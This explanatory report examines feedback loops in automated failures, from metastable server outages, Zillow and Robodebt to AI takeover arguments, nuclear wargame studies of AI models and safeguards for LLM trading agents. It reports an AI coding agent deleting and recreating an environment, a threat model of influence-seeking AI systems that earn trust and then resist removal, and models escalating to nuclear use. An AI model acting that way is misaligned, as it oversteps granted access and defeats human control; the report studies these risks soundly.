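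Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, give the example of a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. The customer's software waits 5 seconds for an answer and then tries again, up to five times. When the queue is short, the first attempt succeeds and the server is only half busy. But if 150 requests are waiting, a new one waits 15 seconds, and the server wastes work on an answer the customer's software has stopped waiting for. If every attempt times out, each request leads to six attempts, so the server receives 30 attempts a second, three times what it can handle, and the queue stays full.

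| New requests per second | Attempts if answers arrive in time | Attempts if all time out | Possible lasting states (capacity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | Healthy |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | Healthy or overloaded |
| 11 | 11 | 66 | Overloaded |

Both states are possible when the load is between about 1.7 (10 divided by 6) and 10 requests a second. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of the lower limit in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, showing that a system can't have a metastable failure if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the maximum amplification. This is another case of hysteresis, because a server that was healthy at 5 requests a second may, after failing, need its load to drop below 1.7 to be sure of recovering.

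The tipping point is a queue of roughly 50 requests, when the wait reaches 5 seconds. It is slightly lower in the probabilistic model in Isaacs and colleagues, at about 40 requests in the queue and 30 waiting to be retried. A surge to 15 requests a second would add 5 a second to the queue, so the queue could reach the tipping point in about ten seconds.

In the simulation, the surge lasted ten minutes. With room for 150 requests in the queue, the server was still stuck half an hour after the load returned to normal, but with room for only 35, it recovered. The server can clear 35 requests in 3.5 seconds, so its answers still arrived in time and it worked through the backlog. The limit of 1.7 is cautious because it ignores the length of the queue.

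Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is only a symptom. They attribute the failure to parts of a system that each respond to a shock in a way that would stabilise that part on its own but destabilises the others. Retrying a lost request is sensible, and so is answering every request in the queue, but together they can keep a server overloaded. In their example, giving original requests priority over retries can prevent the failure without turning customers away. The AWS health checks show the same problem. They protect customers by removing faulty machines, but when they remove healthy ones, less capacity is left for the same traffic.

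Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they found in public reports. The researchers were looking for this pattern and used their own judgement where reports lacked detail, so the 22 cases don't show what share of all outages are metastable.

Companies accept the risk because running below the safe limit is expensive. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the company serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

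AI agents can also cause outages, but few cases are publicly documented. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding agent made by AWS, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025 by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI, and said the interruption affected a single cost-tracking service in one region. Both explanations could be partly right, since an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. Neither involves a feedback loop, so the incident resembles Knight Capital's faulty update more than the October 2025 outage.

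### Zillow's house purchases in 2021

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018. It used an algorithm and human analysts to make quick cash offers, then renovated the homes and resold them. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the company had to forecast prices three to six months ahead to make money (quoted in Fortune, 2021).

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced it was closing its home-flipping business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The division that bought homes lost $881 million before tax that year. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022) puts the average loss at about $25,000 per home sold, before interest, and says 2,000 employees lost their jobs.

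Zillow blamed its forecasts. Barton said that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). If a forecast is too high for the whole market, the error doesn't average out over more purchases, which is also true of the errors the trading models shared.

A company can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average, through *adverse selection*, in which the people who accept an offer are disproportionately those who gain from the forecast's errors. Suppose a company's software values 100 similar-looking homes at $400,000 each. Half are worth $420,000, and the other half $380,000 because of problems that only their owners know about. If the company offers $400,000 for each, only the owners of the worse homes accept. The average valuation error across all 100 homes is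 zero, but the company loses $20,000 on every home it buys.

Real owners know less than this, and many accept a lower price for a quick sale. But Columbia Business School, summarising research by its professor Tomasz Piskorski, says a valuation error of just above 5% can be enough to attract problem homes and cause a collapse in market share. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020), which Piskorski co-wrote, described the conflict between speed and accuracy in December 2020, before Zillow's losses.

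Managers' decisions may have made the losses worse. Investors who sued Zillow alleged that its managers had raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7% to catch up with competitors, and that purchases then more than doubled in one quarter. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) describes these allegations but does not rule on them. In the example of 100 homes, a 7% increase would raise the offer to $428,000, so all the owners would accept. Purchases would double and the loss per home would rise to $28,000, nearly tripling the total loss.

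Zillow responded that it had claimed only "progress" on its pricing models and that its forecasting problems were already public, as Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026) reports. In October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, according to Law360's *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*, so a trial probably won't establish how much the managers' increases contributed.

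Zillow's purchases could also have created a true feedback loop by raising local prices, which its software then used to value other homes, raising its offers again. Algorithmic buyers do seem to affect prices. *Dance with Algorithms* (Xie and Li, 2023) estimates that they raised local home prices by 4.1%, while *The Impact of iBuyers on Housing Market Dynamics* (Harrison, Seiler and Yang, 2024) estimates an effect of up to 2.8%.

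Those estimates cover the presence of all such companies, not how Zillow responded to the price rises it had caused, so they can't give the loop gain. Other evidence suggests that the gain was small. Algorithmic buyers made under 1% of US home purchases in the year before, according to Dwell's *What Role Do iBuyers Play in a Volatile Real Estate Market?*, although their share may have been larger in some cities. *The burgeoning role of iBuyers in the housing market* (Seiler and Yang, 2023) found that they also paid less than people buying a home to live in. While the loop was running, it would have raised Zillow's resale prices. Forecasting errors, adverse selection and the managers' increases can explain the losses without a feedback loop.

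Delay mattered more, because a loss became certain only when a home sold, so Zillow could double its purchases before it knew how the previous ones had turned out. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). At that rate, the extra 6,648 homes alone would have taken more than six months to sell, longer than the period for which Zillow needed to forecast prices. Zillow blamed the backlog on its limited capacity to renovate and resell homes. The investors alleged that it had caused part of the backlog itself by cutting contractors' pay, which led many of them to turn down work.

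### Robodebt, 2016–2019

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software compared the income people reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the software divided the annual income evenly across the year and used the average to calculate a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. This person correctly reports no income while unemployed and owes nothing. But the software spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, which makes it look as though the person earned A$1,000 in each. It concludes that the benefit should have been A$450 lower for 13 fortnights and demands A$5,850. (The benefit rules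 are invented, but the averaging works as it did in the scheme.)

Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. After the automated system started in 2016, it sent up to 20,000 notices a week. The burden of proof also shifted to recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old and could be given a debt if they didn't respond.

The government had several early chances to stop the scheme. In 2014, government lawyers advised that this use of averaging was inconsistent with the law. In March 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and other rulings against the government followed. The government neither appealed these rulings nor changed the rule, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case. A Commonwealth Ombudsman review in April 2017 recommended clearer communication and fairer treatment but did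 not settle whether the debts were lawful.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, 32 months after the first tribunal ruling, and shortly afterwards conceded a test case in the Federal Court. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. The government agreed to refund that money and pay a further A$112 million, and in September 2025 it agreed to another A$475 million in compensation. Two mothers told a royal commission, which reported in 2023, that their sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands.

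The harm from Robodebt grew because the government kept sending notices and ignored the balancing feedback from appeals. There is little sign of reinforcing feedback, since one wrong debt did not cause another and the software did not learn from its own records, as predictive policing software can. Robodebt also differs from cases where a correction arrives late and overshoots, because the tribunal's rulings did not correct the rule at all for more than two years.

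### Fast action and slow correction

In all three cases, automation increased the volume of work without increasing the capacity of some other part of the system to handle it.

| Case | Fast action | Slow or blocked correction | Neglected limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Renewing expired leases all at once | No recovery procedure for the overload | Leases the program could renew before attempts timed out |
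| Zillow | Offers that doubled purchases in a quarter | Losses became certain only at resale | Homes it could renovate and sell |
| Robodebt | Up to 20,000 notices a week | Rulings cancelled individual debts but left the rule in place | Cases that people could check properly |

These limits were discoverable. Zillow's managers could count unsold homes, and AWS already tested its systems at large scale. But a system can handle its normal load and still be unable to restart after an interruption. After the outage, AWS said it would add tests of the lease program's recovery, which had failed.

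How much a faster correction helps depends on whether there is a feedback loop. If Robodebt had sent notices at a steady rate, stopping it in half the time would have roughly halved the number of people harmed. In a metastable failure, ending a surge slightly earlier can prevent almost all of the damage. The server in the example could recover by itself from a surge of a few seconds, but after a ten-minute surge, someone had to intervene.

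## Arguments about sudden and lasting loss across society

Engineers ended the AWS outage by hand, and in 1987 the Federal Reserve helped stop the fall in share prices by promising cash. In both cases, the people who stepped in did not depend on the system that was failing. Several researchers have described how society could lose such outside help, so that an automated failure or a slow drift would do permanent damage.

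*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens huge numbers of people but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never regain its full potential. It classes the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people, as catastrophic. Anyone arguing that a failure would cause lasting loss therefore has to explain both how it would spread and why nobody could undo it later.

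### Automation failures that nobody could undo

In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how society might come to rely on automation that it could not reverse. Software can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would give Bob the kind of society he wants, because that result takes years to emerge and is hard to measure. He argued that as companies and governments automate more of their work, they get better at improving measures such as profits or recorded crime and lose sight of the purposes behind them.

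A second problem is that training may select systems that seek influence for themselves. Developers try huge numbers of variations and keep whatever performs well, and such a system would perform well because doing so would earn it more trust and responsibility. People would fix small failures as they occurred, but if they did this well, they might never see a medium-sized failure that warned them of a larger one.

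Eventually, people would depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if much of it failed at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then expose some systems to conditions not covered in their training. Their failures would change the conditions for other systems, which would fail in turn. Influence-seeking systems would no longer gain much from cooperating, and people would be unable to remove them after the crisis because the systems would be too capable.

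The claim that many systems could fail at the same time is the easiest part of this argument to defend. Suppose electricity, payments, food delivery, hospitals and policing each have a 1% chance of a serious automation failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five happen in the same month is one in ten billion. If a tenth of each service's failures come from a component that all five share, the chance rises to about one in a thousand, or once every 83 years on average.

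It is harder to show that the damage would last. If no AI systems were seeking influence, people could rebuild with whatever still worked, unless they had lost the skills to do so, as in the delegation models. Critics have pointed out that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might police one another. One reply is that a breakdown doesn't need a joint plan, as when many military commanders in early twentieth-century China became warlords in the same period.

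Another criticism is that it is unclear which failures the argument counts as irreversible. Losing control of an army is very different from losing a payment system, and unless the irreversible failures are named, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the argument.

### Small harms that add up to a collapse

Christiano's cascade needs AI systems with unwanted goals, but the *accumulative* hypothesis in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) does not. In this hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the *decisive* hypothesis, in which a single superintelligent system abruptly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

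Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs (a detail of the story, not a forecast). AI-driven cyberattacks then shut down power grids on three continents. The blackouts set off financial crashes and riots, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

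The equation used earlier for tipping points, dx/dt = r + x − x³, can model this idea. The small harms raise the outside pressure, r, and the trigger is a sudden push to the system's condition, x. When r is 0, only a push of more than 1 tips the system into the damaged state. When r is 0.2, a push of 0.67 is enough, and when r is 0.38, a push of 0.11 is enough. A society could therefore recover from a cyberattack in one decade and collapse after a much smaller one in the next, even if none of the harms in between looked serious.

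Nobody knows whether society behaves like this equation. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the threshold lies, and acknowledges that researchers still have to build and validate models of the feedback. Small harms can also make a system stronger. After its outage, AWS said it would test the recovery process that had failed, so the next fault of that kind may do less damage.

Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, which is somewhat reassuring. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local shock can become global, but not that the damage would be permanent, since trade and travel recovered within a few years. Grey and Segerie cite a 2020 analysis by Rodriguez, who considered an irrecoverable collapse possible but extremely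 unlikely.

### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a lasting loss that needs no trigger. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the US, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, that dependence would shrink, and people would lose much of their power to change things by striking, boycotting or protesting.

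Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work. A strike that halves the amount of work costs the government 40% of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. If that share falls to 10% because most revenue comes from AI companies' profits, the same strike costs the government only 5%.

Several reinforcing loops could drive the change:

- **Lobbying.** Companies that replace workers with AI earn more, and can spend the money on winning rules and public support for further replacement.
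- **Training.** If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI.
- **Competition between states.** A government that keeps people in charge of its economy and army may fall behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to automate even if all would prefer not to.

Some remedies could move the problem elsewhere. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would protect people from poverty, but it would leave them dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden.

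In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, an ideology that harmed its followers too badly would run out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading one without human followers.

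The best evidence for the argument is an analogy with *rentier states*, which live off income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But it still taxes its citizens' work, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government stopped needing workers. Labour's share of US income has also stayed near 60% for over a century, despite many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. A long, steep fall in labour's share would support their view.

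### Resistance as balancing feedback

People might resist such a loss. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only reinforcing feedback and leaves out organised opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the US to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

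The objection is fair about emphasis but overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, elections and revolutions. They argue that AI would weaken all three, for example by helping police to prevent unrest before it starts. The historical examples show that people resist, but the machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation. The outcome depends on how strong the resistance is compared with the forces driving automation, and neither side has measured that.

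Resistance to AI can also be dangerous. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden upheaval that people cause because they expect very powerful AI to arrive soon. A panic or violent conflict over AI could therefore do great harm before AI itself could.

### Military escalation

In a military crisis, the balancing feedback comes from leaders who pause to check a warning or contact the other side. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises earlier warnings by Scharre and Johnson that automated systems could act faster than people can deliberate.

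The speed of a feedback loop matters even when the gain per response stays the same. Suppose two countries' automated systems respond to each other's moves, and each response is 20% more forceful than the last, a loop gain of 1.2. Their leaders need half an hour to work out what is happening. If each response takes ten minutes, there are three in that time, and the force used grows by a factor of 1.7. If each takes one minute, there are 30, and unless one side runs out of weapons first, the force grows by a factor of 237.

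Payne's own study tests how AI models escalate, but not how speed affects them. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, sometimes against each other and sometimes against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew about the change.

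| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance.

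Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. But the games with deadlines also had different crisis stories, which may explain part of the difference. The study is not direct evidence that machines would act too fast for people to intervene, because the deadlines were turn numbers rather than limits on thinking time, and no human leader was present.

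*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), is a much larger test but has no feedback. Eight models answered 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios, five times each, by picking one option from a list. In the crisis scenarios, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons most often, but in only 1.9% of answers. A model gave the same answer all five times in just 43% of cases, so an official who asked once could easily get unrepresentative advice.

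GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. If it had a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them in about a quarter of games of 16 turns, the average length in Payne's study. It actually used them in 64%. The difference could come from each side responding to the other, which would be reinforcing feedback, or from Payne's scenarios or a game that rewards winning. Running the same crisis with and without a responding opponent would help separate these explanations.

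Developers have since released newer versions of the models in both studies, and neither study shows how governments would use such models. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still influence those decisions through the assessments and options it gives officials. Officials with little time might simply follow its advice, though this risk is untested.

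### A simulation of AI progress, public harm and regulation

*System dynamics* is a method for simulating many connected feedback loops. A *stock* is a quantity that builds up or drains away, such as the number of unemployed people. *Flows* are the rates at which a stock rises and falls. The links between stocks can include delays.

In 2026, a research team used this method to model AI capability, public harm and regulation. In the model, better AI attracts investment and speeds up research, which improves AI further. Better AI also causes harm, and public anger at that harm leads to regulation that slows AI progress. Activists strengthen this balancing loop, and industry lobbying weakens it.

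The team looked for published research to support the causal links, but the simulation relies heavily on judgement. Every quantity runs from 0 to 1, and for AI capability the team defined 1 as full artificial general intelligence. The simulation represents major scandals, which are unpredictable in reality, as a smooth rate of incidents. When it produced a seemingly implausible result, the team reconsidered the logic behind it. The team has not yet systematically varied the settings to see which results hold up. The simulation can therefore show what the team's beliefs imply, but it can't forecast whether regulation will keep up with AI.

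One finding comes from a smaller model of a growing capability and whatever limits it. These equations behave in the same way:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

C is the capability and L is the strength of the limits on it, measured in the same units. The gap between them changes at a rate of (a − b) times its size. If b is greater than a, the gap closes and the capability levels off. If the two are equal, the capability grows at a constant rate, and if b is smaller, it grows exponentially. With a starting gap of 1 and a = 0.3 per year, the capability rises by 3 in total if b = 0.4 per year, and by 6 if b = 0.35. These values are invented, and nobody has measured a or b for real AI regulation.

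The result also assumes that the limits respond to the current gap, although the team describes delays at every step from an incident to a new law. If the limits respond to the gap as it was τ years ago, it isn't enough for b to be greater than a. The delay must also be less than

arccos(a/b)/√(b² − a²),

which is 2.7 years when a is 0.3 and b is 0.4. With a longer delay, the country swings between too little regulation and too much, and the swings keep growing. If AI progress and the regulatory response both became twice as fast, the longest safe delay would fall to under 1.4 years. A government that kept pace in every other way would still have to notice problems and act on them in half the time.

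### Slow adoption and contained failures

Slow adoption of AI would leave more time to correct mistakes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI might speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control.

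A 2026 survey of UK financial firms supports this view. Most of the firms had deployed AI agents, but very few gave them broad autonomy. Organisations that give AI control of important tasks slowly can find many faults while the damage is still small. This is a strong objection to Christiano's cascade, which requires society to automate many essential services before learning how they fail.

The prospect of extra time is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who assume gradual change. More time helps only if people notice the problem and have the power to act on it. Robodebt's faults were easy to understand, but the Australian government took years to stop it. Kapoor and colleagues consider institutions an important source of stability but think they need serious reform. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

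A second reply is that people have contained every automated crash so far, including the 2010 flash crash and the AWS outage. These cases count against the idea that automated failures easily become permanent. But each recovery depended on something outside the feedback loop, such as a pause in trading, willing buyers or engineers who could still do the work by hand. If that outside help disappeared, past recoveries would no longer be a good guide to future ones.

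A third reply is that a diagram of a feedback loop shows which things affect each other, but not how strongly. Suppose that corporate profits influence culture, culture influences laws, and laws influence profits. If each link passes on half of a change, the loop gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, so a disturbance quickly fades. Adding more links of the same strength weakens the loop further, even though the diagram looks more alarming.

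Separate loops can add up, however. Eight loops that all run through corporate profits, each with a gain of 0.125, would have a combined gain of 1. Neither a long list of loops nor the weakness of each one is enough to show how strong they are together, so someone has to estimate the strength of the links.

### From a local failure to a lasting one

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they rely on, even if no AI gains control of anything. They can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. For example, a bank might lose control of its trading software but still pay its depositors, and a country might lose the bank but still feed its people.

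For a local failure to become a lasting loss for the whole of society, several further things would have to happen.

| Step | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Many organisations fail together | Language models make similar trading errors, and one AWS fault disrupted many companies | Data on AI failures that hit several essential services at once |
| Harm spreads between sectors and grows | Tobacco companies used their wealth to influence laws and culture for decades | An estimate of the loop gain between any two sectors |
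| People can't repair the damage | Simulated workers lose skills, and overloaded servers stay stuck without help | Long tests of whether staff can run essential services without AI |
| The damage outlasts its cause | Simple equations have a second stable state | An automated failure from which a whole society never recovered |
| No unaffected country can help | COVID-19 disrupted economies worldwide | A reason why countries with different technology and laws would all fail |

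Not every argument depends on every step. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues, for instance, doesn't require organisations to fail, since people could lose their influence while everything appeared to work well. But all the arguments require the damage to outlast its cause, though they give different reasons why it would. In Christiano's argument, influence-seeking systems remain in place. In Kasirzadeh's, the institutions that would organise a recovery have broken down, and in the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, people no longer have the economic or political power to reverse the change.

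The third step is the easiest to test, because a hospital or an electricity company can try to work without its AI for a day. A whole society can't safely run the same experiment for a year, so evidence on the fourth step will probably remain indirect.

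## Safeguards and how they have performed in tests

Some safeguards prepare for the aftermath of a failure, as when a hospital practises working without its AI. Others act earlier by checking the information that many systems share, keeping the systems from acting at the same moment, weakening each system's response, or allowing more time for correction. Researchers have tested these early safeguards mainly in simulated markets and on stock exchanges, where every trade leaves a record.

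### Confirming shared news

The fake headline in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* caused a crash because hundreds of agents acted on the same unsourced report. In another test, the agents could act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table shows the average deepest fall under this safeguard and three others, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Outside sale of 120,000 shares | Outside sale of 220,000 shares |
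|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limits that stop an agent trading | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| US exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Confirmation removed the effect of the headline but not the effect of the two sales, because in those cases the agents were reacting to prices. It also has to work almost every time. When the check failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in at least 80% of runs, and when it failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. In both cases, about 200 agents believed the headline, roughly the number that could crash the market with no controls. A check with a fixed failure rate therefore protects a market less as the number of agents grows.

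Confirming a story is also harder in practice than in the simulation, where the fake headline never had a second source. A real news site might copy the first report, making it look confirmed. Checking who published a story isn't enough either. The real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed would probably all have passed that check, because they came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

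Using several AI providers protects against a fault in a shared model, but Kohli's simulation showed that it doesn't help when every provider makes the same mistake. Changing how the software sold shares cut the resulting fall from 1.22% to 0.64%.

### Keeping systems from selling together

Kohli compared each of the three changes to selling with several ways of making the advisers' opinions less alike. The first change gave clients' software different risk rules, so that some accounts reacted to a rise in volatility sooner than others. The second spread each sale over five days. The third, a participation limit, capped the advisers' combined trading at 10% of a normal day's volume once it passed 20%.

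| Change | Effect on the tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | No measurable change |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each adviser's views | +12% |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% |
| Participation limit | −35% |
| Varied risk rules | −52% |
| Last three together | −63% |

Having more providers made no difference because the risk rules, not the advisers' opinions, drive market-wide selling. Adding noise made clients trade far more and left them worse off by the equivalent of 2.3% a year.

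Together, the three effective measures cut the tail loss by 63%. They partly duplicate one another. If each removed its own share of whatever the others left, the combined cut would be about 76%. In the combination, the participation limit restricted trading on only 0.7% of days, compared with 15% when used alone. A tighter limit cut the tail loss by 59% on its own, but it applied on more than half of all days, which makes it more like a permanent restriction than an emergency brake.

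The best safeguard depends on the selling rule. In markets where every client had a volatility rule, varying the rules cut the tail loss by 65%, while slower selling cut it by 19%. Where every client had a loss limit, slower selling cut the tail loss by 34%, and varying the limits had no clear effect. All the volatility rules use the same market data, so selling slowly doesn't stop them from triggering together. Clients with loss limits already reach them at different times, but each one then sells a large block, so slower selling helps more.

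The combined measures cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients. But all 14 are versions of one model, and none includes traders who anticipate the advisers' sales. In 1987, other traders sold ahead of the portfolio insurers' backlog of sales. Traders would have the same opportunity if they knew that the software took five days to complete every sale.

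A participation limit also needs someone to add up trades across competing companies. Kohli tested a method in which each company submits an encrypted total and the system adds random noise to protect individual clients. With 10 million clients, the limit worked as well as it did with exact totals. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on many ordinary days and made it less effective.

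### Limits that stop trading and limits that sell

Selling less after a loss directly lowers the loop gain. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a hard limit outside the language model stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position, and another capped its holding at 300 shares. These limits kept the agents from making the larger outside crash worse. They were less reliable in the runs with the headline, 6% of which still crashed because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

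A stop-loss with the same 3% trigger had the opposite effect. It sold the position instead of freezing it, and these sales led to collapse after 400 of 450 shocks. An automatic halt on the agents' orders didn't solve this, because the stop-loss sales went through the broker, bypassing the halt. The larger outside sale still ended in collapse in all 150 runs.

In the simulation, an investor usually did better by freezing trading and keeping a falling share than by selling it through a stop-loss, though selling can seem safer. This was because the price recovered to the share's true value. Even when that value fell by 8%, investors whose agents had no controls ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind those who kept their shares. But freezing trading can't protect people who have borrowed to invest, as many cryptocurrency traders had in October 2025, because their lenders can force a sale.

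### Automatic halts and false alarms

The automatic halt worked against all three shocks. It froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell by more than three times its normal variation (three standard deviations) within a minute. A simple program applied the rule without consulting the language model, so the halt did not have to wait the roughly four minutes that the agents need to decide.

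Such a sensitive trigger also goes off in calm markets, because the agents' own trades can move the price enough. The cost depended on the model.

| 400 agents in a calm market | Halts per hour, sensitive trigger | Halts per hour, looser trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Luna | 0 | 0 |

Ten-minute halts, at 2.4 an hour, could freeze Gemini's agents for 24 minutes of every hour. The looser trigger, at five standard deviations, still kept every shock within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents, so it looks like the better compromise. The halts may also disrupt trading less than their number suggests, since Gemini's agents traded as much per hour with the halt and a higher cap on holdings as they did without controls.

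The ordinary pause on US exchanges did much worse. It keeps a large stock's price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. It didn't start in any of 300 runs after the fake headline, because the agents' sales were spread over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. If a share falls steadily by 8% in four minutes, from $100 to $92, the five-minute average drops to $96.80 and the band's lower edge to $91.96, so the price never reaches that limit.

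Some buyers in the simulation never left the market, which may make every kind of halt look safer than it is. In the 2010 flash crash, firms' own automatic stops removed buyers along with sellers. A halt that covers only agents could also remove buyers if those agents would have bought.

### Trading rules and proposals

Conventional trading programs already have to work within such limits. Wang and Saxena cite SEC Rule 15c3-5, which requires US brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In the EU, RTS 6 requires algorithmic traders to check orders before sending them and to have a kill function that can cancel every order not yet carried out. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for AI traders, and none described a halt that works without the language model. They also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked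 kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

These rules apply mainly to one firm at a time, so they would stop a repeat of Knight Capital's runaway orders more easily than a crash in which every firm stays within its limits. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, suggested exploring safeguards for the whole market, such as kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She raised both ideas as questions for research. The policy goals would be hard to enforce, since an agent that holds back in a crisis may lose money to one that doesn't.

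### Exchange circuit breakers since 1987

US exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers, which pause trading, since 1988. A pause lets investors reconsider their orders and may attract new buyers. It also gives clearing houses, which guarantee that trades go through, time to check whether their members can pay, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy's *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges have changed the triggers several times.

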